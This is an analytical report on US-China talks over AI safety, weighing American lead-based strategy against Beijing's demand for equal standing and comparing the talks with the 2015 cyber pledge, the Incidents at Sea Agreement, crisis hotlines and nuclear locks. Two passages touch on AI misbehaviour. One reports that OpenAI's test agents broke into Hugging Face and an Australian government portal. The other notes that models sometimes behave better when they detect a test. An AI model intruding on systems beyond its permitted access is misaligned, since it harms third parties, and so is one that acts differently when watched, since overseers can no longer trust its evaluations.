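In its AI Action Plan of summer 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the Trump administration promised that victory would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Werbach contrasts this with the Biden administration's view that a country could lead the AI race but would not necessarily win it. A government that expects to win outright can put off whatever slows it down, including dealing with dangers it would have reason to address if the race had no end. The Trump administration narrowed the government's work on AI safety and standards to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), where a catastrophe could harm national security. According to a White House adviser whom Werbach quotes, it also wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware.

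Bessent argues most forcefully for keeping the lead over China. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that if China pulled away, America's large defence budget would not protect the country. This could be true if AI could defeat other weapons, for example by finding flaws in the software that controls them, but the administration would still have to determine how large a lead is enough.

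Bessent also credits the U.S. lead in AI for China's willingness to talk. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he told CNBC during the May summit that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. But Chinese experts had called for talks months earlier, and Beijing first agreed to them in 2023. The United States was ahead throughout, so the timing doesn't show whether its lead made China willing.

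On 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But he also said that the technology, while "almost completely good", had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, which would rule out far more kinds of regulation, but most reports quote the word as "globalist".

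After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference and added that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible if Trump means he will accept inexpensive rules agreed directly with Xi but no global regulator. He has not said what a moderate rule would contain.

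His record at home is similar. In December 2025 he signed an executive order to limit state laws on AI, except those on child protection. In September 2026, when technology executives asked for a slower pace, he answered that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing.

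His administration does not object to all international coordination, either. At the G7 summit in June, the administration and the leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. China is not among the signatories listed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington seems to accept international standards when it leads the group that sets them.

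### American models as a defence

The administration also argues that America's lead protects other countries. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

The first half of this claim is false. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July, and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government portal and that other laboratories reported similar incidents. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks, but his main example is also doubtful. On 12 November he said that a Chinese model had shut down refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores. Three days earlier, French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks,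 according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Both accounts could be true, because Bessent says Iran used Chinese AI. But he offered no public evidence, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no one has independently confirmed the claim.

The second half is more plausible. If American models find a software flaw several months before Chinese open-weight models can, defenders have those months to repair it. The Treasury began talking to large banks about AI risks in March, worked with the 11 largest to fix weaknesses, and planned to do the same with smaller ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*, Bessent has also described Project Gold Eagle, which collects what federal agencies learn about cyber resilience.

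This argument supports a lead of some months and early access for the people who repair software. A longer lead helps only if those people need the extra time. Even then, it doesn't help a foreign hospital or supermarket that no one has warned, which is a reason to share information about software flaws widely, perhaps even with China.

### McGuire's case for pressure and narrow talks

Chris McGuire, who led U.S.-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that Washington can keep its lead and still discuss safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May summit, he recommends limiting talks to safety and running a campaign of "maximum pressure" to tighten export controls and widen the U.S. lead.

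He argues that a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could threaten both countries, and that in the long run only cooperation can deal with that danger. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind and treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. As evidence, he cites the 2024 Geneva talks, where China's delegation complained about chip controls. As long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, he expects it to reject or break any agreement that limits it.

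McGuire considers three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or widen its lead. He prefers widening the lead. If it grew from eight months to 18 or 24, he argues, China would see American AI as a profound threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. China would have little bargaining power, but it would keep an agreement because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

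His plan lets Washington begin talks without giving anything up. The administration has followed part of it. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Washington tightened access to chips on 16 November, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days later. Pressure and dialogue can therefore coexist for a while, although the November session of the official dialogue remains unconfirmed.

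The prediction that a wider lead would make China agree to limits has less support. McGuire notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the first agreements followed nine months later. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, so by his account the two sides agreed only after a crisis frightened them both, despite years of American superiority. He also says any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, so his plan depends on future models making verification possible.

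Widening the lead would take time as well. An eight-month lead, for example, would take ten months to reach 18 months if Chinese progress stopped completely. If China continued at half the American pace, the lead would take 20 months to reach 18 months and 32 months to reach 24 months. Both countries would need some way to handle accidents in the meantime, which is presumably why McGuire would allow narrow talks at all.

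Other American analysts object to his plan for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for seeking agreements that limit what either country can build, because this turns a technical exchange into an arms control negotiation. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy would start by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement, and hopes this would draw both countries back from an all-out contest for supremacy. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talking but advises Washington to sign nothing. It argues that AI has nothing treaty signatories could count the way they counted naval tonnage, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

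### Does a lead buy caution?

Supporters of a U.S. lead often say that it gives the country time to be cautious, and the arithmetic supports this. A country eight months ahead that stopped for six months while its rival continued would lead by only two. A country 24 months ahead could stop for a year and still lead by 12 months. The actual loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from during a U.S. pause.

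But a lead allows for caution only if someone chooses to use it that way. Amodei would, while Bessent says that the United States is clearly ahead but "must stay ahead" and "can't pause on AI" because China won't. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If an eight-month lead is too small for any pause, Bessent has not said how large a lead would be enough.

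Competition among American companies weakens the argument further. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders often blame China for their haste, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. A company two years ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor may be only weeks ahead of an American one. It could not safely slow down unless its American competitors did too, which would require domestic rules or an agreement between the companies.

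The opposing claim is that seeking a larger lead speeds up the race. McGuire writes that the hacking capability of AI models doubles every four months. If that rate held, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable at hacking as China's, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. These figures are crude, but they show why a gap that reassures Washington would alarm Beijing. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

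McGuire could reply that China may be unable to race much faster, however frightened it is, because he expects it to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He may be right in the short run, but over several years the same fear gives Beijing more reason to build its own chip industry, steal models or interfere with American data centres. The existing American lead probably gives defenders useful time, but there is little evidence that a much larger lead would make either country more careful.

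### Beijing's equal standing

Xi Jinping supports AI safety but objects to how Washington invokes national security. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". He objects mainly to blacklists and export controls, which Washington justifies on security grounds and Beijing regards as ways to keep China behind.

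Bessent has given Beijing good reason to want a say in the rules. He told CNBC in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models "and then roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites this remark as evidence that Washington means to compete over global norms as well as models. A Chinese official who read the remark would reasonably ask whether the dialogue was meant to produce joint standards or to get China's consent to American ones.

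Beijing prefers to govern AI through the United Nations. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the "main channel" and that China would continue talking to the United States on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

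China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to set governance rules and treat AI as a public good. Xi presented the idea to APEC leaders in November 2025 at a meeting Trump did not attend. Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, and in June 2026 Beijing was stepping up preparations, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

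The case for these proposals is that AI made in two countries will affect all the others, which should therefore have a voice. Many of those countries also resent their dependence on American technology, so Beijing can expect more support in a large forum than in bilateral talks with Bessent. But a body of nearly 200 states would move slowly, and most of them have no frontier developers to regulate. Washington might also doubt the neutrality of an organisation that China designed and hosted, as Beijing doubts the neutrality of American standards.

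Xi's complaint about security also applies to China. Its early AI rules focused on political control of what chatbots could say, which reflects a very broad idea of security. Beijing also wants more than technological equality. Werbach quotes Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI.

When American executives called for a slowdown in September, the Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and said all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Beijing has reason to object. The calls came mainly from the leading companies, and a general slowdown would keep the Americans ahead, as Amodei's version is meant to. Still, the executives' motives don't change how serious any danger of losing control is, and the ministry's dismissal fits badly with Xi's own warnings about that danger.

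Neither government will slow down, Washington because China might catch up and Beijing because it is behind. When Bessent said China won't pause, he was predicting what it would do if the United States paused alone. Neither government has tested how the other would respond to a joint pause.

### Are safety talks containment by another name?

Before the September summit, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke takes this fear seriously because Chinese officials have already seen Washington use security arguments to restrict trade.

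Much in American policy supports it. McGuire openly recommends talks and pressure as parts of one plan, and expects China to have little leverage in the negotiations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In November, Washington and nine partners issued a declaration on the technologies that China most wants.

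In the talks themselves, Washington does not appear to be using safety to slow China. Bessent has asked for warnings about incidents, comparisons of how the two countries test models, and protection against criminals and terrorists, none of which would limit what Chinese companies may build. Trump also rejected the executives' proposals for a coordinated slowdown, which would have been useful to a government trying to hold China back. According to the Fudan researchers, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies around the time of the May summit, though with conditions Beijing disliked.

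Containment is therefore part of American policy, but so far Washington has pursued it through export controls and not through the safety dialogue. Beijing can't be sure this will last. If Chinese officials admitted that a Chinese model had caused an accident, Bessent would have better evidence than he had for the French supermarkets, and he could use it to argue for new restrictions. The officials might decide it was safer not to disclose the accident.

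Americans, in turn, suspect that Beijing will offer cooperation on safety in return for chips. Carnegie Endowment researcher Scott Singer says that Washington rejected such a bargain in 2024 and should do so again. Greer's statement suggests that the administration agrees. The two governments can therefore lower each other's suspicion if Washington keeps demands for limits on Chinese technology out of the talks and Beijing keeps out its requests for chips.

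### Domestic pressure on Washington

Congress had passed no major AI safety law by mid-September 2026. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described it as divided and inactive, and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. However, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

The outlook changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. They will take control in January. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025, as investors worried about stricter regulation. Trump then told CBS that he would work with Democrats on guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States a distant second to China, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian news site Vesti. Some Democrats want far more than guardrails, including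 Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

None of the commitments made to Beijing since 2023 is a treaty, so Trump can continue the dialogue without the Senate's consent. Congress could help by requiring companies to report serious incidents, since the government can't warn China about accidents it doesn't know about. It could also make the talks harder by tightening export controls, and Business Standard reports that an alleged spying scandal at Nvidia has emboldened members who want to do so. If Congress demanded more safety at home and more pressure on China, it would be following much of McGuire's advice, whether or not Beijing kept talking.

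Voters also put pressure on the U.S. government. Many Americans oppose new data centres near their homes, and Trump warned in August that this backlash could give China the upper hand. Bessent's direst warnings about a Chinese victory seem partly aimed at these opponents. These warnings may persuade some people to accept a data centre, but they also make compromise with China harder to defend.

The administration is not united either. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but he played them down in November, saying that all officials were "committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times. Lutnick led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in September, while Bessent handles China. Bessent is also wary of the large laboratories that want regulation. He told a House committee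 that they must not gain "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit them and shut out competitors, and he favours more open models. Yet he calls China's open models dangerous, so he would have to explain why American models that anyone can download are safer.

### Domestic pressure on Beijing

Beijing faces no comparable election, but its ministries and companies also want different things. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises assessments of chatbots before companies offer them to the public. Thorbecke cites findings by the research group Concordia AI that the regulator's attention has moved from political content towards agents. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 percent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The regulator therefore has more expertise to bring to technical talks than China's delegation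 showed in Geneva.

Chinese companies have moved more slowly. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. McGuire says that both the companies and government leaders call export controls the greatest obstacle to Chinese AI. Many of the companies also release open-weight models, which win them users abroad, so limits on open release would hurt them more than their American competitors.

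The security agencies reveal the least. McGuire reports that leading military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officers who think this way would probably oppose inspections or limits on training, but a warning line would require much less of them. Liu Chong and Li Yan, whose institute has links to the Ministry of State Security, have both proposed ways to manage AI risks with Washington. Their writing suggests that parts of the security establishment will tolerate limited cooperation, though neither speaks for the ministry.

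### The overlap that remains

Some proposals are compatible with both priorities, because they would neither reduce the American lead nor place China under rules written in Washington.

| Proposal | Effect on the American lead | Effect on China's equal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious incidents | None, if the message leaves out technical secrets | None, if both sides report on the same terms |
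| Comparing methods of testing models | Small, since some tests reveal what a model can do | None, if both sides contribute methods |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | None | Possibly unequal, since many of China's best models are open-weight |
| A joint slowdown | Depends on the terms, but Trump expects it to help China catch up | Negative in Beijing's view, since the Americans would stay ahead |
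| Global rules made through the UN | Negative in Trump's view | Positive |

The first two proposals are the easiest to accept. Bessent says he wants "common goals and common threats", and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named shared risks as the main subject for the talks. On the Chinese side, the Fudan researchers say both countries have a national security interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from using AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also see little prospect of comprehensive cooperation for now.

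Keeping models from criminals, the goal Bessent emphasised in May, may divide the two countries even though it sounds like the least controversial one. American companies can cut off suspicious users of their closed models, while Chinese companies can't recall their open-weight ones. A strict protocol would therefore demand a larger change from Chinese developers, and Beijing could call it containment with some justification. The two sides could avoid this by testing every model for the same dangerous skills before release and holding all of them, including American open models, to the same standard.

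## Whether past pledges and hotlines changed behaviour

Governments can easily promise to warn a rival about an accident, but such promises are hard to enforce. Rivals have made similar promises about hacking, naval manoeuvres and crisis calls, and have sometimes helped each other keep nuclear weapons safe. The records are incomplete but allow some comparison of how governments behaved before and after these steps.

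### When a promise is informative

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and don't bind the speaker. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically that cheap talk can still inform a listener if the two sides want similar things. The closer their interests, the more precise the speaker can credibly be. If two ships are approaching each other in fog, a captain who radios that he will turn to starboard is probably telling the truth, because a lie could sink both ships. A buyer who tells a seller that he can't afford to pay more is less believable.

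Honest and dishonest governments both have reason to promise restraint, as the stag hunt described earlier showed, so a government usually learns nothing from a rival's promise.

Promises can be more informative when they expose a government to some loss. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways this can happen. A government "sinks costs" when it accepts the loss in advance, whatever it does later, for example by moving troops. It "ties its hands" when it suffers the loss only if it breaks its word, perhaps because voters or allies would punish it.

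Fearon was writing about threats, but the difference also matters for promises of restraint. Suppose, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, that each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both push on, while a government that pushes on alone gets 5. If a government has given up 1 in advance, it still does better by pushing on alone (4) than by holding back with its rival (3). If it would instead lose 2 for breaking its promise, pushing on alone brings only 3, compared with 4 for holding back, so a government that expects its rival to hold back will do the same.

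Andrew Kydd studied how states reassure each other in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A signal is reassuring if an honest government would send it and a cheat would not, and a large sacrifice alone doesn't ensure this. In the example above, being believed raises an honest government's payoff from 2 to 4 and a cheat's from 2 to 5. The cheat would accept a larger loss to be believed, so the signal has to hurt the cheat more. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors might reduce an honest government's payoff by 1 through lost secrets and a cheat's by 4, because the inspectors would find its forbidden project, so only the honest government would agree to it.

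Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew troops and agreed to destroy more missiles than the Americans did. A Soviet leader planning to attack would have been unlikely to do either.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. They did not rule out spying for political or military purposes. By the theory's standards the promise was a weak signal, because it was easy to make and a breach would be hard to prove.

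The most detailed public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them into American networks. More than 60 intrusions were under way in February 2013 and only a handful in April 2016, according to a press report reposted in China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years, and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

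However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and thought that someone might have arranged it to spare him bad publicity. It offered three explanations for the longer trend:

- Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends.
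- Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in public, beginning with FireEye's own report on an army unit in February 2013.
- Washington had begun to punish hacking. It indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, authorised sanctions in April 2015 and was reportedly preparing to impose them just before Xi arrived.

The third explanation fits Fearon's theory well, because the threat of sanctions gave Beijing something to lose if it broke its word. According to China Watch Canada, American officials also said in late 2015 that the Chinese army had scaled back its commercial spying after the indictments. But the army reforms took place over the same years, and the intrusion counts can't separate the two effects.

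The monthly counts have other weaknesses. They include intrusions still in progress, so a long one appears in many months. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, depending on who its customers were. It could also count a break-in only after someone discovered it, so the figures for the latest months were probably too low. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that the hackers had become better at hiding. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told the magazine that investigators often could not tell whether intruders worked for the state or wanted commercial secrets, but that they were no longer seeing data theft on the same scale as before.

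Some intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One had been collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them. Navigation software is useful to both armies and manufacturers, so an outsider could not tell whether this intrusion broke the pledge. Kimmel calls the pledge "unenforceable" because it depended on the hackers' intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge.

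American officials later reported that the theft had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that managed their networks, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The two countries were by then in a trade war, which gave Washington a motive to publicise the case, but the indictment described specific thefts in detail.

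The pledge therefore deserves little credit for the original fall. It may have prolonged the lull, and it gave American officials an agreed standard to cite when they complained.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet naval forces harassed each other for much of the 1960s, bumping hulls, aiming guns and flying low over each other's decks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over the carrier USS Essex, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions.

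The agreement set no limit on the number of ships or weapons. It told captains and pilots how to behave near each other on the high seas, as Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out article by article. Commanders had to:

- stay well clear of the other side's ships and avoid disrupting its formations
- keep surveillance ships far enough away not to endanger or embarrass the ship they were watching
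- use agreed signals when manoeuvring in sight of each other
- avoid simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships, and launching or dropping objects near them
- keep searchlights off the bridges of passing ships

The two sides also promised to announce dangerous activities, usually three to five days in advance, and to exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Their delegations met every year to review how the rules were working. A 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks on civilian ships as well. At American insistence, the agreement left out encounters between submarines.

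Pedrozo, citing another naval writer, says the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Some of this improvement might have happened without the agreement. Relations between the superpowers were warming in 1972, and the American war in Vietnam was ending. The war had been one of the causes of the earlier incidents, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The evidence from the early 1980s is stronger, because the agreement still worked when relations were bad.

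In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States counted six Soviet violations of the Incidents at Sea agreement in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement, but M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the review was the place to complain about violations and that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but turned down the usual lavish hospitality. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The U.S. Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after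 the Soviets complained.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then hindered the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreed procedure, and the interference ended (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). A general decline in tension can't explain why it ended, because relations in 1983 were among the worst of the Cold War.

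The reviews were useful partly because the U.S. and Soviet navies kept them private. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the first American delegation in 1973 to show no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. U.S. Navy staff had a special stamp for papers that only the two sides could see. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral made an admission that would have been much harder to make in public. He said that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished, according to another article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

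Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the U.S. delegation, thought Soviet naval officers also valued the agreement because it gave them direct dealings with the U.S. Navy and set them apart from the other Soviet services. Twelve NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

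The agreement did not end every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea, where the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through territorial waters. In 2016 a Russian fighter did a barrel roll over an American reconnaissance aircraft. Winkler considers such events rare exceptions, but the Crimean case shows that rules on how captains should behave could not settle a dispute over where their ships were allowed to sail.

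### Similar rules between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing have repeatedly agreed on how their militaries should deal with each other at sea and in the air. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provided for annual consultations. They added rules for ships in 2014, including one against aiming guns or fire-control radars at each other, and rules for aircraft in 2015. Also in 2014, China's navy and 20 other Pacific navies reaffirmed a shared set of signals for unplanned encounters.

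Confrontations still continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The United States chose what to count and when to publish it, and China blamed American flights near its coast. But even if the figure is too high, nobody has claimed a fall in incidents like the one in the 1970s.

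The main reason is probably that the United States and China want different things at sea. The Soviet Union had a worldwide fleet and, like the United States, wanted to sail freely. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which Washington rejects. The article for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed Beijing was ordering its forces to create "tense, uncomfortable situations" so that the Americans would leave. If he was right, Beijing benefited from the danger, and a safety rule would work against its policy.

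The rules also missed many of the ships involved in harassment, because a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover ships outside the navy. Between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from China's maritime and fisheries agencies, according to Pedrozo, and some from civilian boats. In March 2009, for instance, two Chinese cargo ships stopped in front of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency halt.

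Pedrozo opposed a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China, partly because it would give the Chinese navy a prestige it had not earned. This argument is much weaker now that the Chinese navy has more ships than any other. The Soviet experience also suggests that prestige can be useful, because it gave Soviet officers a reason to keep the rules.

### Calls that nobody answered

The best-known crisis line, between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two leaders' messages travelled. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft had taken off. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war. The line could help because Moscow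 read the message and wanted to avoid a clash as much as Washington did.

China and the United States opened a hotline between their presidents in 1998, but it made little difference when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take or return their calls. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when difficult issues arose.

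China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The maritime agreement helped the two countries review the collision months after the danger had passed, when their officers discussed it at a special meeting in Guam that September.

The two defence ministries opened the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the link. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese army did not answer.

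Beijing gave its reason five days later, when defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and that this irresponsible act had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing was treating the call as part of normal relations, which it could withhold to show displeasure, while Washington saw the link as a safety device for such moments. Beijing may also have had a strategic motive. If it wants American forces to feel at risk near its coast, as Paparo suggested, a reliable crisis line would undermine that aim by making their presence safer.

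China has often suspended whole sets of talks in the same way. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it halted military, law enforcement and climate talks. Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, but a government that cuts contacts to show anger will tend to cut them when misunderstandings are most likely. Diplomats can sometimes fill the gap. Secretary of State Antony Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the United States shot down the balloon. Even this relatively quick meeting would have come far too late in a fast-moving accident.

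### What the United States told its rivals about nuclear safety

Rivals have sometimes gone beyond warnings and helped each other prevent accidents. In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using the weapons. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it.

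The Americans told the Soviets what the locks on their nuclear weapons were for but kept the detailed designs secret. Soviet engineers could build their own version once they knew the idea. The Soviet Union later used its own locks, though it isn't clear how much the American hints contributed.

China asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, but Washington refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. It gave Russia more help that decade, including secure railcars and protective containers for moving warheads. Such equipment reveals little about a warhead's design, whereas engineers have to build an advanced lock into the weapon itself.

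Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses U.S. dealings with Moscow and Beijing to explain when helping a rival with safety technology succeeds. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), success depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Complex safety technology requires more trust because the two sides must cooperate closely on technical work, and each risks exposing sensitive information.

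The same distinction probably applies to AI. An American official could tell a Chinese counterpart that models sometimes behave better when they detect a test, and Chinese researchers could check this. Helping those researchers build a control system for a particular frontier model would reveal much more about how such models work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the area.

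Sharing safety methods can also increase risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes increases overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Unlike a coded lock, which made a weapon safer without making it more powerful, a method that makes an AI agent more obedient also makes it more useful, and its owner may then give it more to do.

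### What the lasting cases had in common

| Commitment | Precision | Regular use | Reason to comply | Who ran it | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 cyber pledge | Low, since a breach depended on intent | Too little to settle disputed cases | Avoiding sanctions | Political leaders | Intrusions were already falling, and Washington later reported renewed theft |
| Incidents at Sea | High | Annual reviews and attachés | Avoiding deaths, plus prestige for the Soviet Navy | The two navies | Reported incidents fell by more than half |
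| U.S.-China military rules and lines | High for ships and aircraft, but no duty to answer a call | Interrupted by political disputes | Weak for Beijing if risk helps to keep Americans away | Defence ministries under political direction | Confrontations continued and calls went unanswered |
| Nuclear locks | A clear idea, with the designs withheld | Not needed once the idea was public | Each side protected itself | Weapons specialists | The Soviet Union used locks, for reasons that remain unclear |

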